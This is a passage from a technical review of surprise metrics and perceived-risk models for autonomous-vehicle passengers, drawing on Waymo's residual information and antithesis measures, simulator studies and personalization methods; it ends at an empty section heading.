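With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the car swerves when the passenger gave that a 2% probability, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits. Suppose instead that the passenger has seen a cyclist wobbling ahead and gives a 60% probability to swerving, 30% to slowing and 10% to continuing. The same swerve has a surprisal of only about 0.7 bits.

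One drawback of surprisal is that even the most likely outcome scores above zero unless it was certain. If a car could pull into any of eight equally likely parking spaces, its choice scores 3 bits, although it wouldn't startle any passenger. Surprisal also requires separate outcomes, while a car's position varies continuously. Researchers can sort positions into bins, but halving the bin width roughly halves each bin's probability, which adds about one bit to every score.

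Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, proposed residual information to solve both problems. It compares the outcome with the one the observer thought most likely:

R(x) = log₂ [max P / P(x)]

The most likely outcome always scores zero. The size of the bins has less and less effect on the score as they shrink, because it scales both probabilities in the ratio by nearly the same factor.

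| Passenger | What the car does | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Residual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the cyclist | Continues | 90% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Has not seen the cyclist | Slows | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Has not seen the cyclist | Swerves | 2% | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Has seen the cyclist | Continues | 10% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Has seen the cyclist | Slows | 30% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Has seen the cyclist | Swerves | 60% | 0.7 | 0 |

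A passenger who has seen the cyclist will be most surprised if the car carries on as before. A car that always changed its speed and direction as little as possible to avoid surprising its passengers would therefore sometimes surprise them.

A sudden maneuver can be more startling in a very predictable car because passengers are more confident about what the car will do. After many smooth rides, a passenger might put the chance of a swerve at 0.1% instead of 2%, and the swerve would then carry 10 bits of surprise.

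It is less clear how well bits correspond to what people feel. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite an experiment by Macedo and colleagues, in which people reported their surprise at outcomes after learning how likely each one was. The likeliest outcome caused no surprise, which supports the zero in residual information. But the formula that best fit the reports was a different one:

log₂ [1 + max P − P(x)]

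For the passenger who has not seen the cyclist, this formula gives nearly the same value for slowing (0.86) and swerving (0.91), whereas residual information gives 3.5 and 5.5. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues rejected the older formula because it depends on the size of the bins and has no clear meaning in information theory. These are sound mathematical reasons, but the researchers did not test residual information against people's reports of surprise.

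### Bayesian surprise and antithesis

Surprisal and residual information score an outcome regardless of whether it changes what the observer expects next. They can also respond late when applied to a vehicle's position. A car that has braked at 6 meters per second squared for 0.2 seconds is only 12 centimeters behind where it would otherwise have been. If it keeps braking, it will be more than 4 meters behind a second later.

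Bayesian surprise measures how far new evidence shifts the observer's belief about what is coming. If P is the belief before the evidence and Q the belief after it, Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

B = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

Suppose the passenger who has not seen the cyclist looks up again and now sees them. The probabilities for continuing, slowing and swerving change from 90%, 8% and 2% to 10%, 30% and 60%. The Bayesian surprise is

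0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.08) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.02) ≈ −0.32 + 0.57 + 2.94 ≈ 3.2 bits

If the car then swerves, the swerve has a surprisal of only 0.7 bits. Most of the passenger's surprise came earlier, from what happened in the street rather than from the car.

The weakness of Bayesian surprise is that it counts changes of belief that wouldn't surprise anyone. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a vehicle on a highway with its turn signal on. The driver may be about to change lanes or have forgotten to switch the signal off. If an observer gives each possibility a 50% probability and the vehicle stays in its lane, the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit, even though the observer was ready for either.

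The same researchers designed antithesis to leave out such changes. It adds up the terms of the Bayesian surprise only for outcomes that were unexpected beforehand and have become more likely:

A = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)], for outcomes with S(x) > H and Q(x) > P(x)

Here H is the average surprisal under the old belief. For the passenger who has not seen the cyclist, H is about 0.54 bits. Slowing and swerving both have higher surprisal than that, so both count as unexpected. Both become more likely when the cyclist comes into view, and antithesis is 0.57 + 2.94, or about 3.5 bits. In the turn-signal example, neither outcome has above-average surprisal, so antithesis is zero.

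The cutoff H can be too strict. If the observer had given the lane change a 40% chance and staying in the lane 60%, the lane change would score 1.3 bits and count as unexpected, though few people would be surprised by something they had given a 40% chance. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues acknowledge that other cutoffs are possible and suggest adjusting the cutoff to make the measure more or less sensitive.

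### Scores for recorded traffic

Researchers can't directly measure the probabilities a road user has in mind, so Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at Waymo used a neural network's forecasts instead. The network learned from real traffic to predict where a road user will be, based on the lanes, the traffic lights and everyone's recent motion. Each forecast is a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, one for each path the road user might take.

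To compute residual information, the researchers compared a vehicle's actual position with the network's forecast from one second earlier. For the two measures of changing belief, they compared the network's new forecast of the vehicle's position 0.2 seconds into the future with its forecast for the same moment from two seconds earlier.

The researchers tried the four measures on two events recorded by Waymo's cars. In one, a vehicle suddenly cut in front of another. In the other, a vehicle stopped abruptly during a right turn, and the one behind had to respond. The researchers expected the measures to peak at those moments. Surprisal stayed above zero even when nothing surprising was happening, most clearly in the second event. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise was.

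Comparisons with older forecasts gave peaks that were higher and began earlier. Looking 0.2 seconds ahead produced the highest antithesis peak for the cut-in but the lowest for the sudden stop, so no single timing setting was best.

The team chose both events because they were surprising, so applying the measures to them was a demonstration rather than a test. Two events are also too few to show how often the measures would miss a surprise or raise a false alarm. The researchers left open how to filter out surprises that don't matter to the observer, such as a pedestrian suddenly crossing a path in a nearby park.

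### Surprise and the time it takes to react

If these ideas describe real people, surprise should help explain when drivers act. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, based a model of drivers' reactions on surprise. A driver on an open freeway expects the car ahead to keep going. Its brake lights contradict that belief, and the evidence builds as the car appears to grow larger, until the driver brakes. Brake lights in front of a red signal don't start this process, because the driver was expecting them.

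The researchers analyzed 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a US study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They kept only events in which the driver was unimpaired and watching the road. For each event, annotators marked the first surprising evidence and the moment when it had become unmistakable. The time between the two is the ramp-up time u, and it predicted the response time in seconds:

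response time = 0.63 + 0.47u

Traditional methods use a fixed response time instead, such as 1.25 seconds for brake lights. The formula gives that value only when the evidence takes about 1.3 seconds to build. Waymo (2022) points out that these methods tend to predict responses that are too late in fast-developing situations and too early in slow ones.

Engström and colleagues then applied the formula to four simulator studies, where it explained 62% of the variation in average response times. When the evidence ramped up over 0.7 seconds, drivers responded in 1.04 seconds, and the model predicted 0.94. When it ramped up over 3.6 seconds, drivers responded in 3.16 seconds, and the model predicted 2.36. The test covered only four averages, but three were demanding because their ramp-up times were longer than any in the original data.

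The model gives some support to the idea that violated expectations drive behavior, but its annotators followed written rules about what a driver should find surprising and didn't know what each driver expected. The model also covers only emergencies in which a driver has to act. A passenger has no brake pedal, so the car's data has no braking response to show when they were surprised.

### Surprise that could have happened

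In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) scored how much surprise a driving scene could produce. They changed one vehicle's motion in a recorded scene and calculated how much a neural network's forecasts for the other road users shifted. The score is low on an open road, where the others would drive on much as before, and higher in a tight merge, where a small change by one vehicle could force another to brake hard.

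The best version replaced the vehicle's recent motion with other short pieces of driving, such as a left turn or a lane change. It measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are, so in the cyclist example it would be the same whether "swerving" meant half a meter or three meters, as long as the probabilities didn't change.

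Ding and colleagues compared these scores with human judgment. Five people each chose the more interactive scene in 1,000 pairs from the nuScenes collection, and the researchers trained a model on those choices and used it to rank all the scenes in their validation set. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the scores agreed perfectly with that ranking.

| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Surprise potential, Wasserstein distance | 0.83 |
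| Surprise potential, Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.79 |
| Simple rules, such as speed or distance to other vehicles | Below 0.3 |

However, the annotators judged interaction, and a busy merge can be highly interactive without surprising anyone. The correlation also compares the surprise scores with a model of the annotators' choices rather than the choices themselves. That model and the scores both use motion prediction, so they may share some errors. Ding and colleagues attribute most of the scenes that scored too high to unstable predictions.

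The scores were also related to danger. When the researchers sorted the scenes into five groups by surprise potential, two test planners had shorter average times to collision in the higher-scoring groups. This makes the method useful for finding difficult test scenes, but the result doesn't show that the scenes would alarm a passenger.

### Why surprise does not measure urgency

A surprising maneuver isn't necessarily urgent. None of the four measures includes the distance to a hazard or the braking needed to avoid it. If a passenger thought a swerve had a 2% chance of happening, it carries 5.6 bits of surprise whether there is a truck in the next lane or no other vehicle in sight. A planner that used a surprise score would still need a separate measure of danger.

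In *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Mao (2026) examined this difference using drone recordings of cut-ins on German highways. In a cut-in, a vehicle changes lanes in front of another. Mao compared the surprise measures with time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. A gap of 60 meters at 30 meters per second is a headway of 2 seconds.

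One rule flagged a cut-in if it left the following car a headway of 3 seconds or less. The other flagged a cut-in if residual information was unusually high and so was Bayesian surprise, antithesis, or both. A measure was unusually high if it was above the level it exceeds 5% of the time in ordinary car-following.

Together, the rules flagged 1,225 cut-ins. Both flagged 941 of them. The headway rule alone flagged 275, and the surprise rule alone flagged nine, all with headways between 3.0 and 3.8 seconds. So almost every cut-in that the surprise rule flagged was also close, but the surprise rule missed about 23% of the close ones. A driver can leave very little room while moving much as the model predicted.

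Mao also labeled a sample of events by hand as safety-critical or not and tested how well each score separated the two groups. An average precision of 1 means that every critical event ranked above every non-critical one.

| Score | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Time headway | 0.982 |
| Antithesis | 0.949 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.912 |
| Residual information | 0.781 |

Mao concludes that the surprise measures don't capture urgency and should complement headway instead of replacing it. Residual information probably did worst because it gives a high score to any unexpected movement, including a lane change with plenty of room.

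The size of headway's lead is less trustworthy because the hand labels seem to depend partly on headway, and such labels favor a headway score. In an example from the appendix, a borderline cut-in counts as critical with a headway of about 2.7 seconds, just under the thesis's 3-second limit. Mao did not test other classic measures, such as time to collision, in this comparison.

The thesis also used crude beliefs, based on the assumption that every vehicle would hold its speed and direction, regardless of turn signals or the shape of the road. With these beliefs, even antithesis scores were rarely low. In ordinary car-following, the median was 1.15, compared with 1.74 for Bayesian surprise. Better forecasts might therefore change how the measures compare, but the formulas would still not account for urgency.

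Mao applies these thresholds only around lane changes. A system that monitored surprise continuously would also need much higher thresholds, because these would mark about three minutes of every uneventful hour as surprising.

### The passenger as observer

Most of this work scores the behavior of other road users in recorded traffic. The same methods could score a self-driving car, but again mostly as seen from outside the car. In James (2023), published by *Waymo*, Dinparastdjadid describes a company principle that its cars shouldn't surprise other people on the road. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues expect predictable driving to increase the trust of a car's own users too, but they don't test this in their study.

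Measuring how much a maneuver surprises a passenger requires a model of what the passenger knows. If a car swerves to avoid a cyclist the passenger hasn't noticed, the car's own forecast can't be used, because the software has already planned the swerve and gives it a probability close to 100% and a surprisal of almost zero. A forecast from an outside observer with a full set of sensors would also underestimate the passenger's surprise, because that observer would have noticed the cyclist.

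*Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (2012) describes a traffic forecasting service that looked for conditions that would surprise its users, which are not always the ones that are unusual in the data. The service compared the state of each traffic bottleneck with what a typical user would expect, and sent an alert if a surprising jam lay on the user's commute at the relevant time. However, its model represented a typical commuter, and passengers in the same car can expect different things.

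A passenger may also not be watching, and the car can't be sure. Suppose a cabin camera suggests a 70% chance that the passenger has seen the cyclist. The expected surprisal of a swerve is then

0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 5.64 ≈ 2.2 bits

Averaging the beliefs first would be a mistake, because no passenger holds the blended belief. It would give the swerve a probability of 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 2%, or 42.6%, and a surprisal of only 1.2 bits. Even the figure of 2.2 bits leaves out the more important fact, a 30% chance of a 5.6-bit surprise.

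A passenger who is reading also relies on an old belief about where the car is. Waymo's researchers compared events with forecasts that were one or two seconds old, but a passenger may have last looked up a minute ago and so have little idea of the car's exact position. Almost nothing would then count as surprising under a score based on position. The passenger may still be, say, 99.5% sure that the car is on its own side of the road. If they look up and see that it has crossed the center line, as at the roadworks, the surprisal is about 7.6 bits. A passenger's score should therefore cover simple facts such as which side of the road the car is on or whether it is moving. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues note that their methods also work for such broader categories.

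Passengers also feel the car move. In the earlier braking example, the car was only 12 centimeters from its expected position after 0.2 seconds, too little for most passengers to see. But they can feel the braking almost at once, even with their eyes closed, and may not know why the car is braking. For passengers who aren't watching the road, comparing expected and felt acceleration might measure surprise better than comparing positions.

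None of these studies asked passengers how surprised they were. Researchers could record where riders were looking before each maneuver, ask them to rate how surprising it was, and check which measure best predicts the ratings. They would have to include gentle but unexpected maneuvers as well as sudden ones. Otherwise, a score that only detected hard braking could look like a good measure of surprise.

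## Predicting what a particular user will find alarming

Passengers differ in how much danger they feel and how they respond to it, so a surprise score alone can't predict who will be alarmed.

### Expected but alarming, unexpected but welcome

To predict what will alarm a particular person, a car has to estimate what that person expects it to do, what they have noticed on the road, how much risk they feel, and how strongly they react to that feeling.

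Suppose a robotaxi joins a freeway from a short ramp while a truck approaches in the nearest lane. The passenger has been watching and is almost certain that the car will pull in ahead of the truck. When it does, the passenger is hardly surprised but may still be frightened. A few minutes later, on a city street, a pedestrian steps off the curb. The passenger thinks the car hasn't noticed the pedestrian and expects it to drive on, but it slows gently to a stop.

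| | Merging ahead of the truck | Stopping for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| What the passenger expects | The car will merge | The car will drive on |
| What they have noticed | The truck closing in | The pedestrian stepping out |
| How much risk they feel | A lot, during the maneuver | A lot beforehand, little once the car slows |
| How they react | Grip the door handle | Relax |

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, observed something similar. Their 32 participants sat in a moving simulator that reproduced a real drive around a bend to a stop sign, and they turned a knob to report their comfort from 0 to 10. The car drove in either a calm or a more dynamic style, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. In the calm style, the pedestrian had no significant effect on how low comfort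 fell, and some participants said the timely stop increased their trust. In the dynamic style, the pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort, although the car braked in exactly the same way. What had changed was how bad the outcome would be if the car failed to stop.

Expectations also affected how the ride felt. Before the last four runs, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant then found a dynamic run more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it was the same run.

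### What a person expects

A program can represent a user's mental model as a set of probabilities for what the machine will do next. *Expect the unexpected*, a master's thesis at Radboud University (Kerstholt, 2023), tried this with a cooperative card game that people played with artificial partners. The model was a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next step based on the current state of the game. It predicted that a person would find a move unexpected if the move's probability fell below a threshold.

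Kerstholt measured success with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of events in each category that the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1. A model trained on games between computer players scored 0.53, no better than chance, while one trained on human games scored 0.65. Accuracy varied widely between participants and depended heavily on the threshold.

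That is a modest success in a game with far fewer possibilities than a city street. Still, it suggests that a model of passengers' expectations should learn from people rather than from software. A car can also use a passenger's history, since someone who has ridden through the same awkward left turn 20 times probably knows what the car does there.

### What an absorbed passenger notices

Many passengers will spend the ride looking at a screen. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such passengers on real roads in *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*. Twenty people, 16 of them men, watched funny animal videos on a tablet in the back of a modified Renault Espace near Eindhoven in the Netherlands and imagined that the car was driving itself. A partition hid the human driver, and a dummy steering wheel in front of the participant turned with the real one. Each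 participant rode the same 17-kilometer route twice, once with a wristband that vibrated before certain maneuvers.

The time participants spent looking around ranged from 0.4% to 66% of a ride, and the number of brief glances ranged from 4 to 88. But individuals were fairly consistent between their two rides, with a correlation of 0.84 for time spent looking around and 0.55 for the number of glances. A car could therefore use one ride to estimate how much a passenger will watch the road on the next, though these two rides were on the same route on the same day.

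Participants who looked up from the video could still be surprised. One saw a clear road, expected the car to keep its speed, and felt slightly endangered when it suddenly slowed. Another expected the car to overtake a slow vehicle and noticed that it didn't. Someone absorbed in the video would have missed that, and one participant pointed out that viewers may not notice a lane change either. Another felt overwhelmed on looking up to find the car somewhere new. Passengers who aren't watching the road are more likely to notice hard braking than a lane change or a failure to overtake, and several participants described noticing it.

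Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention. When participants wore the wristband, the time they spent looking around did not correlate with how distracted they said they were from the video. Dong and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and did not count surprises, so their study shows that correct driving can surprise people, but not how often.

### Why the car shouldn't simply copy its passenger

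In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a car to drive as they do. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile route in a driving simulator. In a later session, they rode through parts of it in cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell them that one style was their own.

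Nine of the 15 students preferred a driving style different from their own on at least one of four tasks, and overall the students chose a significantly more defensive style than their own. But on each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was theirs, while 46% to 67% misidentified their own. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

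The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others, changing lanes around a slow car, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own. The result therefore doesn't show that every passenger wants a gentler version of their own driving. The test also appears to have treated each student's choices on different tasks as independent, which overstates the strength of evidence from only 15 people. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the braking.

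Craig and Nojoumian found a similar result in a larger survey, *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, which asked 352 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), the averages were 0.48 for their own driving and 0.38 for the car. People who distrusted the technology wanted the car to drive more cautiously than they did, while the two scores did not differ significantly among those who trusted it. However, Basu and colleagues' results suggest that people may not describe their own driving accurately.

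Personalization may also bring little benefit. *Designing The Drive* (2025) describes a simulator study in which comfort ratings did not differ between a standard style (4.6) and a personalized one (5). In the doctoral dissertation *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu questions the assumption that a user's driving shows what they want from a car, and aims to learn a passenger's preferences across different environments.

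### Corrections, ratings and choices

A system that gets feedback from its user does not have to infer their wishes from how they drive. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, several of whom work for Porsche, built a cruise control that learns from its driver's pedal presses and changes to the set speed. The feature is Level 1, so the driver still steers.

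After a driver corrects the car's speed with a pedal, the software applies the correction slightly earlier on the road and then averages it with the original plan, because people tend to react late and too strongly. If the car takes a bend at 60 kilometers per hour and the driver speeds up to 70, the software plans about 65 for the next trip. If the driver speeds up to 70 again, it plans about 67.5 for the trip after that.

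In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance repeatedly drove a 4.5-kilometer country road. They intervened for 55% of the driving time with the standard version and 23% with the adaptive one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. The adaptive version kept earlier changes to the set speed, and the researchers counted only new changes, which explains part of the drop in interventions. Everyone also tried the standard version first, so practice may have improved the adaptive version's results.

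A car that adapts to its user without saying so can create new surprises. Six people preferred the standard version to the adaptive one overall. Several drivers liked the new speeds but rated the adaptive system lower because it didn't explain them. The software had also learned from accidental inputs, and drivers found it irritating to undo what it had learned.

Robotaxi passengers have no pedals, so the company has to ask them. A rating is quick to give, but one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. Asking which of two rides was better avoids this problem. If the rides have values u_A and u_B to the passenger, a standard model gives the probability of choosing ride A as

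P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

If the values of two rides differ by 1, the passenger has a 73% chance of choosing the better ride, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. The software works backward from the choices to estimate the values. But each answer shows only which ride the passenger preferred, and two rides on real streets also differ in traffic and weather. A passenger may prefer the second ride only because no truck came near the car.

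### Models of perceived risk

Models of perceived risk estimate how dangerous a situation feels from the positions and speeds of the vehicles, so they can give a prediction before the passenger has rated anything. One well-known model, the driver's risk field, comes from Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*. It divides the road into a grid and computes

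perceived risk = Σ (belief that the car will be at a point × cost of being there)

The cost is high at a parked truck and low on empty road. The belief is greatest near the car and fades along its predicted path. On that path, at distance s ahead, its strength is

a(s) = p(s − vt)²

where v is the speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and p sets the steepness. Suppose t is 3 seconds and a truck is 15 meters ahead. At 10 meters per second, the strength is p × (15 − 30)² = 225p. At 20 meters per second, it is p × (15 − 60)² = 2,025p, so doubling the speed makes the truck count nine times as much. The field also widens with distance and in sharp turns.

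In the model, a driver does nothing about the risk until it exceeds a personal threshold. This is a natural way to represent individual differences, since a nervous person would have a lower threshold. Kolekar and colleagues set realistic values for the model using a single volunteer, who made ten drives normally and ten at a higher speed. They then found that the model agreed with published findings on how drivers behave in seven kinds of situation, such as bends, narrow lanes and overtaking.

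However, the field represents a driver's uncertainty about their own perception and steering, whereas a passenger is uncertain about the car's and can't correct them. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that people's belief in their own ability to take over was one of the strongest predictors of the risk they felt during takeovers. Adding this and other measures of the driver's state to a model based on personal characteristics reduced its error by 26%. A robotaxi passenger can't take over, so a threshold learned from someone's driving may be too high when that person is a passenger.

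*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) uses a different measure, called PCAD. It calculates how much the car's velocity would have to change to reach a safe range, and treats a larger change as a greater risk. It was designed for the average driver, but its parameters can be adjusted for individuals.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of such models in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*. They showed 2,164 people videos of 105 simulated highway events, such as a vehicle merging and then braking hard. Participants rated the most dangerous moment in each six-second clip on a scale of 0 to 10, giving 141,628 ratings in total. The researchers used these ratings to infer how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, then trained a neural network to predict those curves from the vehicles'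 motion.

| Model | Average error on new events |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.51 |
| PCAD | 1.62 |
| Driver's risk field | 2.12 |

The researchers fitted all three models to the same training events, but the neural network is much more flexible and had 36 inputs. The curves were also estimates. In a separate simulator study where people continuously reported risk, the method reproduced their reports with an average error of 0.29.

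The curves show how long perceived risk lasts, which a single rating does not. Two clips had similar peaks, 5.41 and 5.11, but average perceived risk was 5.41 in the first, which showed the car following another closely throughout, and only 2.78 in the second, which showed brief braking. A planner that avoids only sharp peaks might therefore follow other vehicles at a distance that keeps its passenger tense for miles.

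As risk rose, the network also gave more weight to signs of conflict, such as closing speed and the braking needed, and as risk fell, it gave more to distance and speed. If passengers do the same, they may not relax until the car has restored a comfortable gap, even if it has already stopped closing in.

All these results describe groups of people. He and colleagues showed that their network could adapt to a new kind of traffic situation from ten examples, which cut its median error by 8% to 41%. They did not test whether it could adapt to a new person.

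### Faces, skin and heartbeats

A car could use bodily signals to detect alarm without interrupting the passenger. Facial expressions seem especially promising because software can distinguish fear from surprise or happiness, whereas sweating may indicate fear, motion sickness or mental effort.

van Elburg and colleagues tested facial emotion recognition on the run they expected to be most frightening, the dynamic style with the pedestrian. They could analyze 24 of the 32 participants. Fifteen of them showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight showed a happy expression and four showed surprise. Fear was never the dominant expression, and it made up only 0.19% of the total across all frames, compared with 92% for neutral. Yet the same people had reported a clear loss of comfort with the knob.

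The software is known to be relatively poor at recognizing fear, but the researchers checked the videos and found no obvious reactions it had missed. A smile may be a sign of relief, embarrassment or enjoyment of the simulator, so a car that treated smiling as approval could learn the wrong preferences. The researchers excluded some participants because the software couldn't reliably read their expressions, for reasons including glasses, looking down and skin tone. A fleet that relied on facial expressions would therefore serve some passengers worse than others.

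Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) recorded subtler reactions in *Beyond Overt Reactions*. Thirty people aged 18 to 84 played a word-search game on a tablet in a simulated self-driving car. To cause surprise, confusion or frustration, the researchers had the car's assistant occasionally play the wrong music, get a food order wrong or display a puzzling alert. Participants' ratings confirmed that they noticed the errors, though they rated the confusing and frustrating events as similarly unexpected.

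Measurements of facial muscles and head movement differed on average between normal and unexpected behavior, and between the three intended emotions. But some participants reacted only slightly or not at all, and the researchers have not yet built a detector that works in real time. Parted lips were among the most informative features, but this may partly reflect speech, because participants gave voice commands and had to repeat some when the system failed. None of the events was a maneuver, so the study can't show how passengers' faces react when a car swerves.

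Other signals track alarm somewhat better. When He and colleagues analyzed simulator data from 25 people, they found that pupil size changed about 0.4 seconds before the inferred changes in perceived risk, while heart rate changed about 2.5 seconds after. An alarm based on heart rate could therefore arrive after a short maneuver was over. Neither signal's peak was reliably related to how much risk people felt, and pupils also respond to light, which changes constantly on a real road.

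Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, helped van Elburg and colleagues distinguish the calm driving style from the dynamic one. They then trained neural networks to predict comfort on the 0-to-10 scale. The average error was 1.66 using skin conductance, 1.33 using the car's acceleration, and 1.35 using both, so adding skin conductance to the acceleration data did not improve the predictions. But the training and test data contained the same few recorded drives, which favors the acceleration model, so skin conductance might be more useful on varied roads.

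These studies don't settle which measure best reflects what a person feels. Politeness, memory or a wish to seem calm can bias ratings, while bodily signals respond to many things besides fear. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) recommend combining methods, such as a questionnaire for the overall experience and physiological data for particular moments. They also warn that devices for reporting feelings continuously can be distracting. For a robotaxi, ratings seem the better basis for learning, since a passenger who reports feeling unsafe has a reason to avoid the next ride, regardless of their facial expression.

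### From the average passenger to one passenger

When a passenger has given only a few ratings, a model should rely mostly on data from other people. Suppose a perceived-risk model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how alarming the average passenger will find each maneuver. The car then needs to learn one more number, the passenger's offset, which is how far above or below that average their ratings tend to be.

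Before any ratings, the best guess for the offset is zero. Suppose that offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of τ, and that one person's ratings of similar maneuvers vary with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow bell-shaped distributions, Bayes' rule gives the estimated offset after n ratings as

offset = [n / (n + σ²/τ²)] × average difference from the prediction

Let τ be 1 point and σ be 2 points, so σ²/τ² is 4. A passenger's ratings average 3 points above the predictions.

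| Ratings so far | Weight on the passenger's own ratings | Estimated offset | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.45 |

The estimate barely changes after one bad ride but shifts a lot after a consistent pattern. If the average passenger would rate a firm stop at 4, the chance that a particular passenger rates it 7 or higher starts at 9% and rises to 24% after four ratings.

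A single offset assumes that a person who dislikes hard braking also dislikes close merges. Basu and colleagues found that preferences depend on the situation, so a better model might combine a general offset with smaller ones for each type of maneuver, though it would need more ratings to learn them. The offset may also reflect how someone uses the scale. To check this, the car can ask the passenger to rate an uneventful stretch of road. If that rating is also 3 points above average, the passenger may tend to give high numbers or may be anxious for the whole ride. In either case, smoother braking alone would not bring their ratings down to the average.

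### New passengers and shared rides

A new passenger has given no ratings, which engineers call the cold-start problem. The company could use personal characteristics to guess what will alarm them, but these are weak evidence. In Craig and Nojoumian's survey, men wanted a more aggressive car than women did, with average scores of 0.44 and 0.34. If the scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen man would want a more aggressive car than a randomly chosen woman only about 65% of the time. A default based on gender would therefore be wrong for many people, and some would reasonably object to it.

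Personality may matter too. The University of Michigan describes research in which riders gave safety scores 8.9% to 13.8% higher when they believed the car had a trait such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. Cause and effect are unclear, since a rider who already feels safe may be more likely to call the car conscientious. One researcher imagines a car that contacts the rider's phone when they get in and adjusts its driving style and voice. It would be simpler to start every new passenger with a fairly gentle style and ask for a rating after the first few notable maneuvers.

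When passengers share a ride, the company has to decide whether to minimize their average alarm or protect the most anxious passenger, and better predictions can't settle that choice. Suppose one route would give three passengers alarm ratings of 1, 1 and 8, and another would give all three a 4. The first has the lower average, 3.3 against 4, but it frightens one person badly. More passengers also make it more likely that someone will be alarmed. If each of four passengers has a 10% chance of being alarmed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. In practice, their reactions may not be independent, because one person's gasp can alarm the rest.

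The car must also identify whose preferences it is learning. If a parent orders a ride for a teenager, a rating from the parent's phone may be for a ride the parent didn't take.

### Getting used to it, and saying nothing

Passengers' facial reactions can fade with repetition. When van Elburg and colleagues repeated the frightening run, only one of the participants who had shown a facial reaction reacted again with the same intensity. Half of the others reacted less, and half showed no similar reaction. Their comfort ratings, however, were fairly consistent between the two runs. A monitor that relied on faces might therefore classify passengers as comfortable when only the novelty had worn off.

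Alarm ratings may also fall over months as passengers get used to the car, so older ratings should gradually count for less. But a company could mistake a change in who is riding for habituation. If frightened passengers stop using the service, the average alarm rating falls even though nobody has become calmer.

Silence is another weak signal. Schwager and colleagues describe an earlier learning method that treats every moment without an intervention as acceptable to the human. That assumption is risky with passengers, because most may say nothing even when afraid. Suppose that a maneuver alarms 100 of 1,000 passengers, and that 20% of the alarmed passengers and 1% of the others complain. Then 29 passengers complain and 971 stay silent. Of the silent passengers, 80 were alarmed, so a passenger's silence lowers the chance that they were alarmed only from 10% to 8.2%.

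If the company counted only passengers who complained as alarmed, it would estimate 2.9% instead of 10%. If it trained a model only on those passengers, the model would learn what bothers outspoken people. Asking a random sample of passengers after both ordinary and bad rides would reduce both errors, though some people will ignore the question.

### From the simulator to the road

Most of this evidence comes from simulators or videos, where nobody can get hurt. Participants in the study by He and colleagues watched on a screen and felt no motion, so the researchers emphasize comparisons between events rather than absolute levels of risk.

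Dong and colleagues' on-road study had no simulator group for comparison. A reasonable approach would be to use simulators to rank maneuvers by how alarming they are, then adjust the overall level with ratings from real trips. This would fail if the ranking were different on the road, for example because hard braking is much more unpleasant in a real car than on a screen. A robotaxi company could check this by comparing predicted ratings with those of a random sample of its passengers.

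### What the cabin would record

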